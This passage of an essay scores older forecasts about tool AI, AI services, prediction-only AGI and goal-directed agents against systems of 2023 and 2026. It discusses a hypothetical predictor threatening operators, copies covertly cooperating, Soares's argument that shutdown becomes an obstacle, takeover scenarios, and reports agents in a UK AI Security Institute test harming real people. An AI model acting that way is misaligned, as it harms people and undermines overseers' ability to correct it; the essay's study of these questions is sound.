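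Drexler's prediction was wrong if it covers every agent that can do many kinds of work, because companies now sell such agents for the commercial reasons Gwern had given. It is largely untested in the narrow sense he intended. Today's commercial agents work on assignments from customers, and companies train them centrally and release them in versions, much as he described. No company has shown that customers would get more from an agent that rewrote itself and chose its own long-term goals.

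Drexler was right that capable services would come first, since chatbots answered questions about law, medicine and programming before companies could build reliable agents from them. Ngo had largely agreed about the order. He found it plausible that services would replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before a single superhuman AGI existed, because deep learning might succeed at any task with enough examples without learning to reason in general. But general agents arrived while people still held most of those jobs, although these agents are not yet superhuman at everything.

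Drexler hoped people would have superintelligent advice and security services before they faced dangerous agents. In practice, agents followed soon after chatbots. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and within four years companies were selling agents that worked for days. The companies built the chatbots and agents from the same general models, so each improvement in the services also made better agents possible.

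### Predicting what people approve of

Drexler thought AI could learn what people care about from the enormous record of their opinions. News, novels, court cases, advice columns and films show people acting and others judging them. He also proposed a public game in which players would try to find cases where the AI misjudged people's reactions. Drexler suggested that the resulting model could help Christiano's approval-directed agents generalize from a few human ratings.

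In 2023 he considered this prediction fulfilled. Language models could by then explain that people would object to forced brain surgery as a way to make them happy, which was roughly the treacherous plan in Bostrom's example. Companies also used this knowledge. The reward models behind InstructGPT started as language models trained on a great deal of human writing, and were then trained further on contractors' rankings of responses.

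The prediction was good, but predicting approval solves only part of the problem. Drexler himself distinguished between predicting what an action will cause and predicting what people will think of the result. In the example of the hospital manager who wanted shorter waits, a model of approval can flag the plan if it states that sending ambulances elsewhere will kill a few patients. If the planner has not foreseen the deaths, the plan will seem only to shorten waits, and the model may well predict that people would approve of it.

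A system also has to act on the prediction. The agents in the UK AI Security Institute's test had presumably learned from human writing that people object to attacks on strangers, but they still took harmful actions against real people. A separate model that predicts human approval and could block an agent's actions would be closer to what Drexler proposed, and it resembles the guardrail in Bengio's later plan for a Scientist AI.

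### Who makes the strategic decisions

Drexler accepted that people would hand over decisions to AI where speed was essential, as in missile defense or high-frequency trading. But he expected senior leaders to keep their authority over strategy, because they have more time to choose, more is at stake, and an AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options. For emergencies, leaders could approve a flexible plan in advance or make "a quick, gut choice" from a short list.

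Ngo doubted that this arrangement would last. If a chief executive cannot improve on one AI's advice or another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The company might then combine its narrow systems into one that makes decisions and acts, and give that system an unlimited goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

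Drexler skipped this part of the report in his 2023 review. The evidence since then mostly supports him. OpenAI told reporters in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities and judge the results, according to The Tribune. The company also sorted its agents' work by type and found that high-level planning was rare, Help Net Security reported.

But Ngo's argument applies only once people can no longer improve on the machine's decisions, which has not happened at OpenAI. Its agents still lack good judgment about which research to pursue, so its researchers have a reason to stay in charge. Infobae reported that one of them had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. Some people already delegate more when less is at stake. One Useful Thing's writer, for example, let Claude Fable 5.2 choose which business to start.

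Keeping formal authority may also give leaders less control than Drexler assumed. A leader who picks one of three plans in ten seconds makes the final decision, but the system that left out a hundred other plans may have more influence on the outcome. Drexler wanted advisers that would describe costs and risks without promoting a particular plan, and he thought rival advisers could expose each other's mistakes. Both would help if the leader has time to read their advice.

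### Teams of copies

By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10 percent were running at least 16, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On average, each researcher's agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per calendar day. These teams of agents somewhat resemble both Drexler's services and the agents he hoped to avoid.

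In one project, Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 copies to build an operating system. A copy that writes the keyboard driver has a bounded assignment and stops when the driver works. Other copies can test its code, and an engineer can inspect it. Considered alone, this copy is a good example of a service, even though it is also an agent while it writes and tests the driver.

The coordinating model is harder to classify because it had to break up the job, hand out the parts, respond to failures and keep working toward one result for eight days. Ngo had predicted that combining services for new tasks would require a service with a broad understanding of the world, and probably very long training episodes. He worried that if this overseer had goals, it could use all the other services to achieve them. He guessed that Drexler would want to divide the overseer into bounded services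 too, and thought the two of them would disagree about whether the divided version could compete.

The copies are also less independent than Drexler wanted. He expected AI systems to check one another, and argued that they would find it harder to cooperate secretly the more their abilities, knowledge and roles differed. A thousand copies of one model can have different roles and information, but they share the same training, so if one overlooks an error in the keyboard driver, another may too. In 2023, Drexler noted that developers can make models differ through extra training and instructions, and need not let them communicate or remember earlier work. But the copies have to coordinate, so a manager who wants a fast result has less reason to limit their communication.

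Drexler argued that a group of agents need not behave like one agent. The economy is a good example, since companies compete and no one directs them all. But the operating-system team had one coordinator and one assignment, so for those eight days it is more accurate to call the whole team an agent, with services as its parts. The team's owner had chosen the outcome, and the work had a natural end. If the owner had instead asked it to keep a company profitable, the team would never have finished, even though the copies could have gone on writing and checking code exactly as before.

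## Steven Byrnes and general AI from prediction alone (2019)

Seven months after Drexler's report, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who wrote about AI safety in his spare time, described another way to get general ability without a general agent. Developers might train one system only to predict hidden parts of its data. Of the forecasts made before 2020, this one came closest to describing a language model. It built on the older ideas that predicting text well takes intelligence and that people learn most of what they know by observing the world.

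### Compressing text as a test of intelligence

In 1999 Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist at the Florida Institute of Technology, proposed measuring AI by how much a program can compress a text file without losing information. Better prediction makes smaller files. If a program gives probability p to the symbol that comes next, an ideal code uses −log2 p bits to record it. A symbol with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten.

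Suppose a program compresses "Roses are red" one word at a time:

| Next word | Probability given the words before it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Roses | 1/16,384 | 14 bits |
| are | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| red | 1/2 | 1 bit |

The probabilities multiply to 1/262,144, and the words take 18 bits in total. An ordinary text file uses 8 bits for each of the 13 characters, or 104 bits. Another program can restore the sentence by making the same predictions and using the 18 bits to identify the actual words. If the sentence were "Roses are rod" and the program gave "rod" a chance of one in a million, "rod" would take about 20 bits by itself. A program can save space on "red" only if it has learned something about English and about flowers. Training a language model to reduce its loss, the average of −ln(p), therefore also trains it to compress text.

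*Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahoney, 1999) compared how well programs and people predict text. Earlier experiments had shown that people predict English well enough to compress it to 1.3 bits per character or less, if the text has only letters and spaces. The best of seven programs needed 1.86 bits per character for *Alice in Wonderland*. Mahoney also swapped letters, words and phrases in a novel. The swaps worsened compression more for the better programs, which suggests that those programs had been using some of the grammar and meaning that the swaps destroyed.

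His connection to conversation was more important. In Mahoney (2006), *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, he called text compression "AI-hard", meaning that a solution would also solve the other hard problems of reading and writing. Mahoney's 2009 revision shows how a perfect predictor could pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation. If P gives the probability that people would write any piece of text, the probability of answer a to question q is

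P(a|q) = P(qa) / P(q)

where qa is the question followed by the answer. Suppose a certain question about roses has a probability of 10 in a trillion, and the question followed by "red" has 6 in a trillion. The machine should then answer "red" 60 percent of the time, as people would. It needs no goal of answering well, because the answer is just the likely continuation of the question. GPT-3 later answered questions in essentially this way.

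Mahoney called it an open question whether a program could learn language from unlabeled text alone, though he pointed out that a blind person can learn that the sky is blue by being told. In *Ph.D. Dissertation Status*, an early web page, he estimated that solving AI would take 100 million to 10 billion characters of training text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is more than a trillion characters, over a hundred times his upper estimate, and GPT-3 still made many mistakes no educated person would make.

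Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, turned the idea into a competition in 2006. The Hutter Prize pays people who beat the record for compressing a sample of Wikipedia, which was 100 megabytes at first and a gigabyte from 2020. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* explains that the size of the decompression program counts too, so nobody can win by hiding a copy of Wikipedia inside it. The program must also run on a single processor core in about 100 hours. Hutter still saw compression as one part of a goal-driven agent.

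The rule about size prevented cheating but also excluded large trained networks. GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, 350 times as much as the text in the contest. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that if a model is a terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per character, it has to compress about 800 terabytes of text to save as much space as it adds. The essay concludes that after twenty years the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI. When a related benchmark allowed a graphics processor, a small Transformer soon beat the leading conventional program. The contest's founders were right about prediction, but they expected progress to come from clever small programs.

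### LeCun's cake

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, reached a similar view of prediction by asking how much a learner can get from each example. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and someone wrote online that true AI needed no more big breakthroughs. LeCun called this "completely, utterly, ridiculously wrong", according to Information Age's *DeepMind’s AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook’s AI chief*. He compared intelligence to a cake in which unsupervised learning, which needs no human labels, was the cake. Learning from labeled examples was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry. He said researchers could make the icing and the cherry, but "we don't know how to make the cake".

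LeCun (2017) estimated in *A Path to AI* that a reward provides a few bits of information now and then, a human label provides roughly 10 to 10,000 bits per example, and predicting the next frames of a video provides millions of bits, many of them unreliable. He also quoted a calculation by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. The brain has about 10^14 connections and a person lives for about 10^9 seconds, so the brain has to set about 100,000 connections per second, and only the senses supply enough information to do that.

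Researchers in reinforcement learning answered with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley used it in a 2017 talk to argue that a learner can get a reward from almost any experience. If a robot tries to push a puck to one spot and the puck stops somewhere else, the robot can learn as if that place had been the target. The robot learns more from each attempt this way, but it still has to learn by trying.

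By early 2019 LeCun was using the name "self-supervised learning", and he told a conference that the future belonged to this method with "massive amounts of data and very large networks". He forecast the method extremely well, but was less accurate about where it would succeed first because he had concentrated on video. A language model can assign a probability to each of about 50,000 possible next tokens, but nobody can list all the possible next frames of a film, so a simple video predictor averages the plausible futures and produces a blur. A token provides at most about 16 bits, far fewer than LeCun's millions, but companies could collect hundreds of billions of tokens.

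LeCun expected the resulting system to have goals. In his 2017 design, the predictor was one part of an agent that predicted the results of possible actions and chose the action with the lowest expected cost.

### A world model without an agent

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, published in July 2019, Byrnes (2019) considered what would happen if developers built only a predictor. He suggested that "some future descendant of GPT-2" might answer questions by completing text. A user could type that scientists finally cured cancer in 2030, stop just before the name of the cure, and let the system finish the sentence. Byrnes doubted that such a system needed reinforcement learning at all. To keep it safe, he wanted it to have no concept of itself. A commenter objected that nobody knew how to ensure this, since a system that predicts the world would often benefit from modeling its own effects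 on the world.

By August 7 Byrnes had decided that this restriction was unnecessary. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), he considered general AI trained entirely by prediction, or in LeCun's terms, all cake, with no icing or cherries. He argued that better predictions require a deeper understanding of the world. For example, an expert at a lecture can often finish the speaker's sentences, while a lost listener can only guess that more jargon is coming. To predict the next frames of a film in which a rock falls, a system has to represent that the ground will stop the rock.

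Byrnes thought that training on prediction alone would produce little more than a model of the world. If a hospital's scheduling program is trained by reinforcement learning, it gives orders and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to shorter waits. A predictor trained on the hospital's old records learns which orders people gave and how long patients waited afterward, but training never rewards it for the effects of its own output. The developers still have to find a way to get useful answers from it. Byrnes considered this an interface problem, probably easier than designing a reward for good answers to questions that people cannot answer themselves.

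He also expected that a system trained on human writing would learn human language, behavior and values. If someone asked it how a person might cure Alzheimer's disease in a world without AGI, its most likely answer should be a treatment that works and that people would want. A powerful planner told to eliminate Alzheimer's might instead find a method that met the literal request but horrified everyone.

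This argument is stronger for questions about values than for questions about cures. A model trained on text predicts what somebody would write, and people often write confidently about treatments that do not work. Byrnes saw this problem and suggested labeling reliable documents during training, then adding the same label to each question so that the system would predict the kind of text that usually follows the label.

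He thought a general AI of this kind would be safe in one important respect if its developers followed four constraints:

- The system answers questions and takes no other actions.
- People ask only about imaginary situations that do not involve the system, such as how someone might design a better solar cell if no AGI existed.
- Developers fix the training data and their order in advance, and stop all learning before anyone uses the system. It cannot ask for more data, ask follow-up questions or run other software.
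- Questions and answers go through the system's existing ability to fill in hidden data, and developers do not build a new connection to its internal model.

Byrnes used "safe" to mean that the system would not use its knowledge to plan for effects in the real world. He suspected that some of the constraints were too strict and that he had forgotten others. The second constraint guards against self-fulfilling predictions, and Bengio's plan for a Scientist AI includes a very similar rule.

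### Why training would not reward steering the world

The obvious worry is that a system trained to predict well would try to make the world more predictable. It might threaten people until they gave it files full of zeros. Byrnes answered that gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, looks backward. After each prediction, it changes every parameter θ slightly in the direction that would have made the right answer more likely:

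new θ = θ + η × d ln p(x)/dθ

Here x is the hidden word from the file, p(x) is the probability the model gave it, and η is a small number that sets the size of the change. The formula has no term for how easy the next file will be.

Suppose that printing a threat instead of the most likely word would add 10 bits to the model's prediction error, but that frightened operators would then supply easier text, lowering the error by one bit on each of the next thousand words. The threat would reduce the total error by 990 bits, so reinforcement learning that rewarded total accuracy would strengthen it. Gradient descent on fixed data makes the threat less likely because it doesn't match the word in the file. Under Byrnes's third constraint, the threat could not change the training data anyway.

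This argument is strong on what the training rewards but weaker on what a network might come to contain, since a model of people who make plans may need some ability to plan.

Within two weeks Byrnes had doubts of his own. He noticed that predicting one word often requires looking beyond it. A writer choosing between "a" and "an", for example, has to know the next word. This becomes a problem if the system's answers affect what it reads next. Suppose researchers ask it to name a promising material for solar cells, then give it papers about whatever it names. It expects papers on pyrite to be confusing and papers on hematite to be clear. If it chooses the answer that best fits everything it expects to read afterward, it may say "hematite" because those papers are easier to predict. Its choice would then depend partly on the answer's effect on the researchers, although nobody had given the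 system a goal.

A commenter replied that this would be a mistake in reasoning. If the system names pyrite, it should expect papers about pyrite, even confusing ones, so they are no evidence against pyrite. The commenter added that training one word at a time would not encourage the mistake. Byrnes agreed that it was illogical, but thought a system that judged possibilities by rough shortcuts might make it anyway. He added a note to *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* saying that he was less confident in his argument about gradient descent.

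The commenter was probably right about models like GPT-2, which learn from a fixed collection of text how probable each next word is. The reply is much weaker for later systems, because reinforcement learning rewards them for whole answers, and so for choosing words that help later.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Byrnes called general AI from prediction alone a "live possibility but far from certain". He guessed that researchers would first have to find network designs that worked more like the brain. He thought it somewhat less likely, but not impossible, that enlarging the Transformer would be enough. He gave no dates.

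He already had some evidence from GPT-2, a Transformer with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had announced in February 2019. It learned to predict the next token in about eight million web pages, and could process up to 1,024 tokens at a time. OpenAI then tested it "zero-shot", meaning without any examples of the task. To get a summary, for instance, the researchers added "TL;DR:" after an article, because people online often write this before a short version.

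In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 on questions about a passage of text. It scored 55 out of 100 for how much the words in its answers overlapped with correct answers, equaling or beating three of four earlier systems that had trained on more than 127,000 example questions. GPT-2 did much worse on other tasks. It correctly answered only about 4 percent of a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, and it translated French into English far less well than systems built for translation.

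GPT-3, which OpenAI released nine months after Byrnes's post, was the real test of his forecast. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, but nearly the same design and the same training task. OpenAI was relying on the scaling laws its researchers had just measured.

OpenAI also tested GPT-3 "few-shot", by putting examples of a task in the text before the question. A prompt might give the French for "sea otter" and "peppermint", then the English word "cheese", and GPT-3 would continue with "fromage". None of its parameters changed, so it worked out the task from the text in front of it. OpenAI reported these results:

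| Task | No examples | Several examples |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (score out of 100) | 81.5 | 85.0 |
| Trivia questions | 64% | 71% |
| Last word of a story passage | 76% | 86% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 77% | 100% |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 34% | 80% |

The first row shows how much the larger GPT-3 improved on GPT-2's score of 55 without any training on the task. GPT-3 could also write simple programs and news articles, and readers could hardly tell its short articles from human ones. One system could now do many unrelated things because it had learned to predict text. But even when given examples, GPT-3 added five-digit numbers correctly less than 10 percent of the time. When OpenAI tested whether it could tell if a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than chance.

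GPT-3 was therefore a general system but far from human-level. It confirmed Byrnes's claim that prediction builds a broad model of the world, though by the route he had thought less likely. It did not show that prediction alone could reach AGI.

### How a base model behaves

A base model, which has been trained only to predict text, can respond strangely to requests. When OpenAI asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, it responded with more requests of the same kind, such as to explain gravity to a six-year-old. This was useless to anyone who wanted the explanation, but it was a reasonable prediction, since a page with one such request might well be a list of exercises.

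Users learned to write the beginning of a document that would naturally continue with the answer. For example, a student might type the title of a children's encyclopedia, the heading "The Moon Landing" and the first three words of the article. This resembles Byrnes's idea of a label for reliable documents, except that users had to discover which words worked.

A base model can predict a doctor's advice, a swindler's letter or both sides of a quarrel. When it writes the swindler's letter, it may work skillfully to get the victim's money, but that goal belongs to the character. If the next text is a cake recipe, the model predicts flour and eggs and does not keep working on the victim. It also takes no steps to get more letters to write. GPT-3 is therefore good evidence that a system can be general without pursuing outcomes of its own. It is weaker evidence of safety, because someone could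 connect the model's letters to an email account and swindle real people.

After training models on prediction, companies used human feedback to make them respond to requests instead of merely continuing the text, then used reinforcement learning to make them better at solving problems, and then gave them software to operate. No leading system in 2026 is a pure predictor, although all the leading language models still get most of their broad knowledge from prediction. Byrnes had listed this possibility among his open questions, asking whether a little reinforcement learning could serve as a final step to build the interface.

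Current products also break all four of his constraints. They take actions, and people ask them about the real world. They search for new information and run programs while they work, and developers have retrained the models instead of putting a wrapper around them. His safety claim therefore remains untested for the system he had in mind, a general AI at or above human level that learned only by prediction.

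### Why Byrnes changed his mind

Byrnes gave up on the idea less than a year after GPT-3 appeared. In *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes (2021) predicted that AGI would probably be a reinforcement learner with three parts: a model of the world, a planner, and a "value function" that rates how good each plan or idea is. Such a system would be "obviously goal-directed by design". He considered this the most certain route to AGI because he thought the human brain worked in roughly this way.

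His main reason was that he thought predictors would not be capable enough; he had not decided that they were dangerous. In April 2021 he wrote that GPT-3 handled questions whose answers come to mind directly, as a person might recall the capital of France. Harder questions, he argued, require breaking the problem up, trying an approach, noticing when it fails and trying another. He compared this to a video game, where a player learns which moves are promising by playing. If predictors could neither solve the problem of AI safety nor satisfy people who wanted something more powerful, he thought somebody would build the dangerous agent anyway.

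One commenter on *My AGI Threat Model* suggested that GPT could already predict what a good mathematician would try next, and that a program could check the resulting proofs. Byrnes expected this to work only on toy problems. Another commenter disputed his assumption that AGI would have to keep learning while in use. This commenter argued that researchers had concluded from GPT-3 that they should do an enormous amount of training first and rely on the model to pick up new things from its input text.

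Reinforcement learning later made DeepSeek's base model far better at mathematics, which supported Byrnes's main reason. But he had pictured the system starting from random parameters and learning about the world during one extremely long period of trial and error. As the second commenter had expected, companies started with a predictor instead, so they used the method Byrnes had abandoned as the first stage in building the agents he now feared.

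Byrnes may also have underestimated how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning, since GPT-6 Astra can solve some fairly long problems this way. But that model's training went beyond prediction, so nobody knows how well it would have done with prediction alone.

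## How the forecasts score on the same three questions

Byrnes's forecast looked better in 2020 than it does now, and several of the others also look different now. The table below compares all seven forecasts with the leading AI systems in mid-2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and in December 2026.

By mid-2023, scaling existing methods had produced GPT-4, a single general model that could handle only short tasks and did nothing between questions. By December 2026, after much more reinforcement learning, companies were selling single general models as agents, and the best could finish tasks about a working week long.

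Where a cell has two marks, the first is for mid-2023 and the second for December 2026. Each forecast is scored as if history had stopped on the date of the mark. Writers who assumed an answer without arguing for it get "not addressed". Agency here means pursuing an outcome over many steps, even one that a customer chose. It doesn't require a model to have lasting goals of its own, because nobody can yet tell whether current models do.

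| Forecast | Would scaling be enough? | One system or many? | Agent or not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, tool AI (2011–2012) | Wrong | Partly right | Right → wrong |
| Christiano, prosaic AGI (2016) | Partly right → right | Not addressed | Wrong → right |
| Gwern, tools become agents (2016) | Not addressed | Not addressed | Wrong → right |
| Sutton, Amodei and others on scale (2017–2019) | Partly right → right | Not addressed | Not addressed |
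| Shah, intelligence without goals (2018–2019) | Partly right | Right | Right |
| Drexler, AI services (2019) | Not addressed | Wrong | Right → partly right |
| Byrnes, prediction alone (2019) | Partly right | Right | Partly right |

Six of the 21 cells change, and four of those concern agency.

### Disputable marks

The "right" for Christiano and the scaling researchers is the most generous mark. The best models of late 2026 still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, and a strict judge could withhold the mark until they meet it. But skeptics had expected scaling to stop far short of a week's work. Shah and Byrnes get half credit on the same question because both thought existing methods might be enough but put the chance below 50%. Gwern gets no mark because his 2016 essay was about agency and he didn't foresee how far scaling would go. He admitted in *The Scaling Hypothesis*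 that he was among the many people surprised that GPT-3's size did not bring diminishing returns.

Karnofsky imagined a general tool, but he expected specialized AIs to matter first, so he is half right about unity.

Shah keeps his "right" on agency even though companies now sell agents. He claimed that intelligence does not require goals, and one intelligent system without goals is enough to support that claim. GPT-4 was such a system in 2023, and later agents don't change that. A defender of the older view could answer that GPT-4 was not intelligent enough to count. Claiming that something is possible is also much safer than predicting what companies will sell. Shah made that kind of prediction too, because he expected goal-directed systems by default, and his score on it would change from wrong to right, like Gwern's.

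Gwern's score of "wrong" in 2023 is harsh because he had given no date. Anyone defending him then would have been right to ask for more time. Defenders of the unified-agent picture also ask for more time.

### The record of the unified-agent picture

The writers behind this picture need separate rows, because some of them said much more than others about how general ability would arrive.

| Version of the picture | Would scaling be enough? | One system or many? | Agent or not? |
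|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro and Bostrom | Not addressed | Not addressed | Wrong → partly right |
| Yudkowsky and MIRI | Wrong | Right | Wrong → partly right |
| The same picture, read as a claim about superintelligence only | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not yet decidable |

All of them expected an agent with goals of its own. Chatbots in 2023 did not fit this description. The agents of 2026 partly fit it because they pursue outcomes, but nobody has shown that they have standing goals.

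Yudkowsky made definite claims about the route to general AI. According to Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), the AIs in his 2000s blog posts were hand-coded programs, each with its own design. For years he was highly skeptical of neural networks, which he later admitted was a mistake. He also expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but language models have spent years in between.

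Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump mainly because he thought a program would improve itself. He debated this in 2008 with Robin Hanson, who thought progress would come from many firms building many parts. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky wrote that most of his case had been about self-improvement, but by then he had other evidence. Hanson's view implied that a laboratory would need many components from a market of suppliers to adapt AI to any one field, yet DeepMind had built AlphaGo Zero from a simple design and pulled far ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo, rereading the essay some years later, thought much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, where a plain transformer with a lot of computation beat many kinds of specialized programs. This is why Yudkowsky gets "right" on unity.

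He was also right to dismiss Cyc, a long project to give a computer common sense by typing in facts. In the 2008 debate he said Cyc might understand the word "four" and a few other small mathematical objects, but nothing about the real world. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, another attempt to score old forecasts, finds him obviously right, since current models don't need Cyc's knowledge.

One defender argues that calling Yudkowsky "wrong" on method is unfair, because he never denied that neural networks could work and objected mainly that nobody could understand them well enough to make them safe. On this account he was wrong only about the timing, as nearly everyone was. But in a 2023 interview, Yudkowsky described being surprised by more than the timing. He said he had expected more discoveries like the transformer, and then a final one that would produce something clearly general. Instead,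 he said, OpenAI had apparently taken much the same design as GPT-3, used perhaps 20 times as much computation, and got a system that was maybe just barely general.

MIRI has since accepted that the new route could lead to general AI. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* says that MIRI openly shifted toward work on transformers because of OpenAI's results, and that Yudkowsky said privately that a future GPT plus "a few other things" could threaten human survival. *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to the subject, says that recent progress in machine learning seems to have brought fully general AI within reach.

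### The reply that the claim was about the end state

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, repeated their old conclusion in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Collier called the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence" and objected that almost nothing in the argument had changed although the technology was completely different. They argue that AI will have alien values because companies grow it by training instead of crafting it by hand. Collier points out that Yudkowsky also expected alien values in 2006, when he assumed that people would craft AI by hand.

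*Contra Collier on IABIED*, whose title uses the book's initials, argues in reply that the danger never depended on the route. The book's takeover story deliberately uses an AI that can't improve itself much until after people have lost control. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether one AI will dominate or thousands will act together, describing this as "a hard call". The book's online supplement, *Resources for Introduction*, begins with the heading "Hard Calls and Easy Calls".

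People can reasonably be sure of an outcome without knowing how it will come about. One defender of MIRI gave the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 2^(−60), less than one in a billion billion. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists know the half-life from timing the decay of enormous numbers of atoms, while nobody has observed a superintelligence.

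The reply also suits some writers better than others. Omohundro said in 2008 that his argument did not depend on how people built the AI, so he did not invent this defense after the fact. Yudkowsky had made claims about the route that failed, and those still count in his record. If the picture is a claim about the end state, the chatbots of 2023 don't count against it, but the agents of 2026 count for it only if there is reason to think they are a step toward that state.

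Soares had offered such a reason in 2023 in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, a reply to people asking when those who had expected agents would admit that language models did not want much. He argued that the models' lack of wants and their failure at long projects were more or less the same fact. By "wanting" he meant only a kind of behavior, in which an AI brings about an outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but people might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

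Some arithmetic supports Soares. Suppose a project runs into 20 unexpected obstacles. An AI that gets past each one 90 percent of the time will finish the project only 12 percent of the time, because 0.9^20 is about 0.12. At 99 percent per obstacle, it will finish 82 percent of the time. So a company that trains AI to finish long projects is training it to overcome obstacles, and Soares warned that a person who tries to shut the AI down is one more obstacle.

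This part of his argument has done well. As models became able to work for days, they also became more persistent, sometimes harmfully, as in the UK AI Security Institute's test. But the argument could hardly have failed, since Soares called the connection almost tautological. He also didn't say how long a task AI would have to handle before the danger should appear. One commenter expected him to still be writing the same kind of post even after AI had made research ten times as fast.

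His other claim is riskier and more important. He thought a capable AI's real target was very unlikely to be exactly what its makers intended, just as evolution selected humans for leaving descendants and humans then invented birth control. The agents of 2026 mostly work on what customers ask for and then stop. This is weak evidence against Soares, because an AI with another target might behave the same way while people could still correct it. A reviewer of the post added that an AI could want both to finish a project and to act with integrity, and that the desire to act with integrity could be strong enough to win when the two conflict. The post doesn't discuss this possibility.

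### Simulators

The marks for agency are based on the assumption that a system either pursues outcomes or doesn't. *Simulators* (2022), from the AI safety company Conjecture, argued that this was the wrong way to think about models like GPT-3. A pseudonymous writer called janus published it about three months before ChatGPT came out.

In janus's comparison, a model trained to predict text is like the laws of physics. The same laws govern a general planning a war and a rock rolling downhill, but the laws themselves have no goals. The essay likewise distinguishes the model, a "simulator", from the characters it writes, its "simulacra". A character can have goals and pursue them cleverly, then vanish when the scene changes. From this janus drew the prediction orthogonality thesis, which is that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals, and with any level of skill up to the limit of its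 own ability.

The essay then goes through the older categories. GPT-3 is not much of an agent, because it was never trained on text it had written itself, so nothing encouraged it to make later text easier to predict or to resist being switched off. Byrnes had given a similar reason. GPT-3 is also a poor oracle, because OpenAI trained it to produce realistic text, not correct answers. A model that produced only true statements would be bad at predicting celebrities' tweets. People can use GPT-3 as a tool, but nobody optimized it for any particular job. Nick Bostrom had also described "genies", which carry out an order and wait for the next. InstructGPT behaves like one, but following instructions is only one of the many patterns in human writing.

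If janus was right, some of the marks for mid-2023 are too high. Karnofsky said a tool would have no reason to trick its user. A simulator has no such reason either, but it may write a character who does, so "partly right" would be a more accurate mark for him. Byrnes does better, because he had already described a system that models people without sharing their goals.

The essay fits the systems of 2026 less well. Companies now reward reasoning models for whole answers the models have written, which janus said did not happen to GPT. The essay was about models trained only to predict, so this doesn't refute it, but the best argument against calling GPT-3 an agent no longer applies to the leading products.

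Some critics thought "simulator" was misleading even for GPT-3. Yudkowsky pointed out that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone can multiply 89 by 97 and post the line "8633, 89, 97". To predict the rest of the line from "8633", a model has to find the factors, which the writer never had to do. Training on prediction therefore pushes a model to become more capable than the people it predicts, while the word "simulate" can suggest that it only replays them. janus's essay had made a similar point but used a bad example, a system that supposedly reached top results after learning only from random behavior. A researcher who had tested the system on several tasks replied that with random data it achieved just 4 percent of its performance with expert data.

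### The limits of scoring old forecasts

Drexler gets "wrong" on unity because he expected largely separate systems and OpenAI sells one model for many kinds of work. This mark depends on defining a "service" as a system built for one kind of task. But Drexler also told his readers to focus on services and not on how engineers implement them. In that sense, a service is a job that a customer can order, such as translating a letter, and one model that does a thousand jobs provides a thousand services. Drexler's mark would then be "right", but hardly any useful product could have made him wrong. He admitted in 2023 that he had pictured specialized systems, so the stricter reading is fairer.

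The tables handle conditional claims badly. Nobody has knowingly built a machine that maximizes a far-reaching goal, so the marks can't test the main argument of the unified-agent picture. Christiano, by contrast, gets full credit for a condition that he said was only more than 10 percent likely.

Stated probabilities would help, because they show how much a writer risked. A common measure is the Brier score:

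(p − o)^2

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Christiano's "more than 10 percent" could mean 11 percent or 90 percent. If prosaic AGI has now arrived, 11 percent would score 0.79 and 90 percent would score 0.01.

The emails between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn are a rare case with probabilities for both sides. Tallinn thought Karnofsky was at least 99 percent sure that the first general AI would be a tool, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would turn it into something else. Tallinn himself put the chance of all three below 10 percent. If chatbots count as the first general AI, the combined claim is false, because companies later turned them into agents. On Tallinn's figures, Karnofsky would then score about 0.98 and Tallinn less than 0.01. The table still marks Karnofsky "right" on agency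 in mid-2023, because it covers only the claim that the first general AI would be a tool.

The marks are not independent, so adding them up would be a mistake. The shift from chatbots to agents alone changed four cells.

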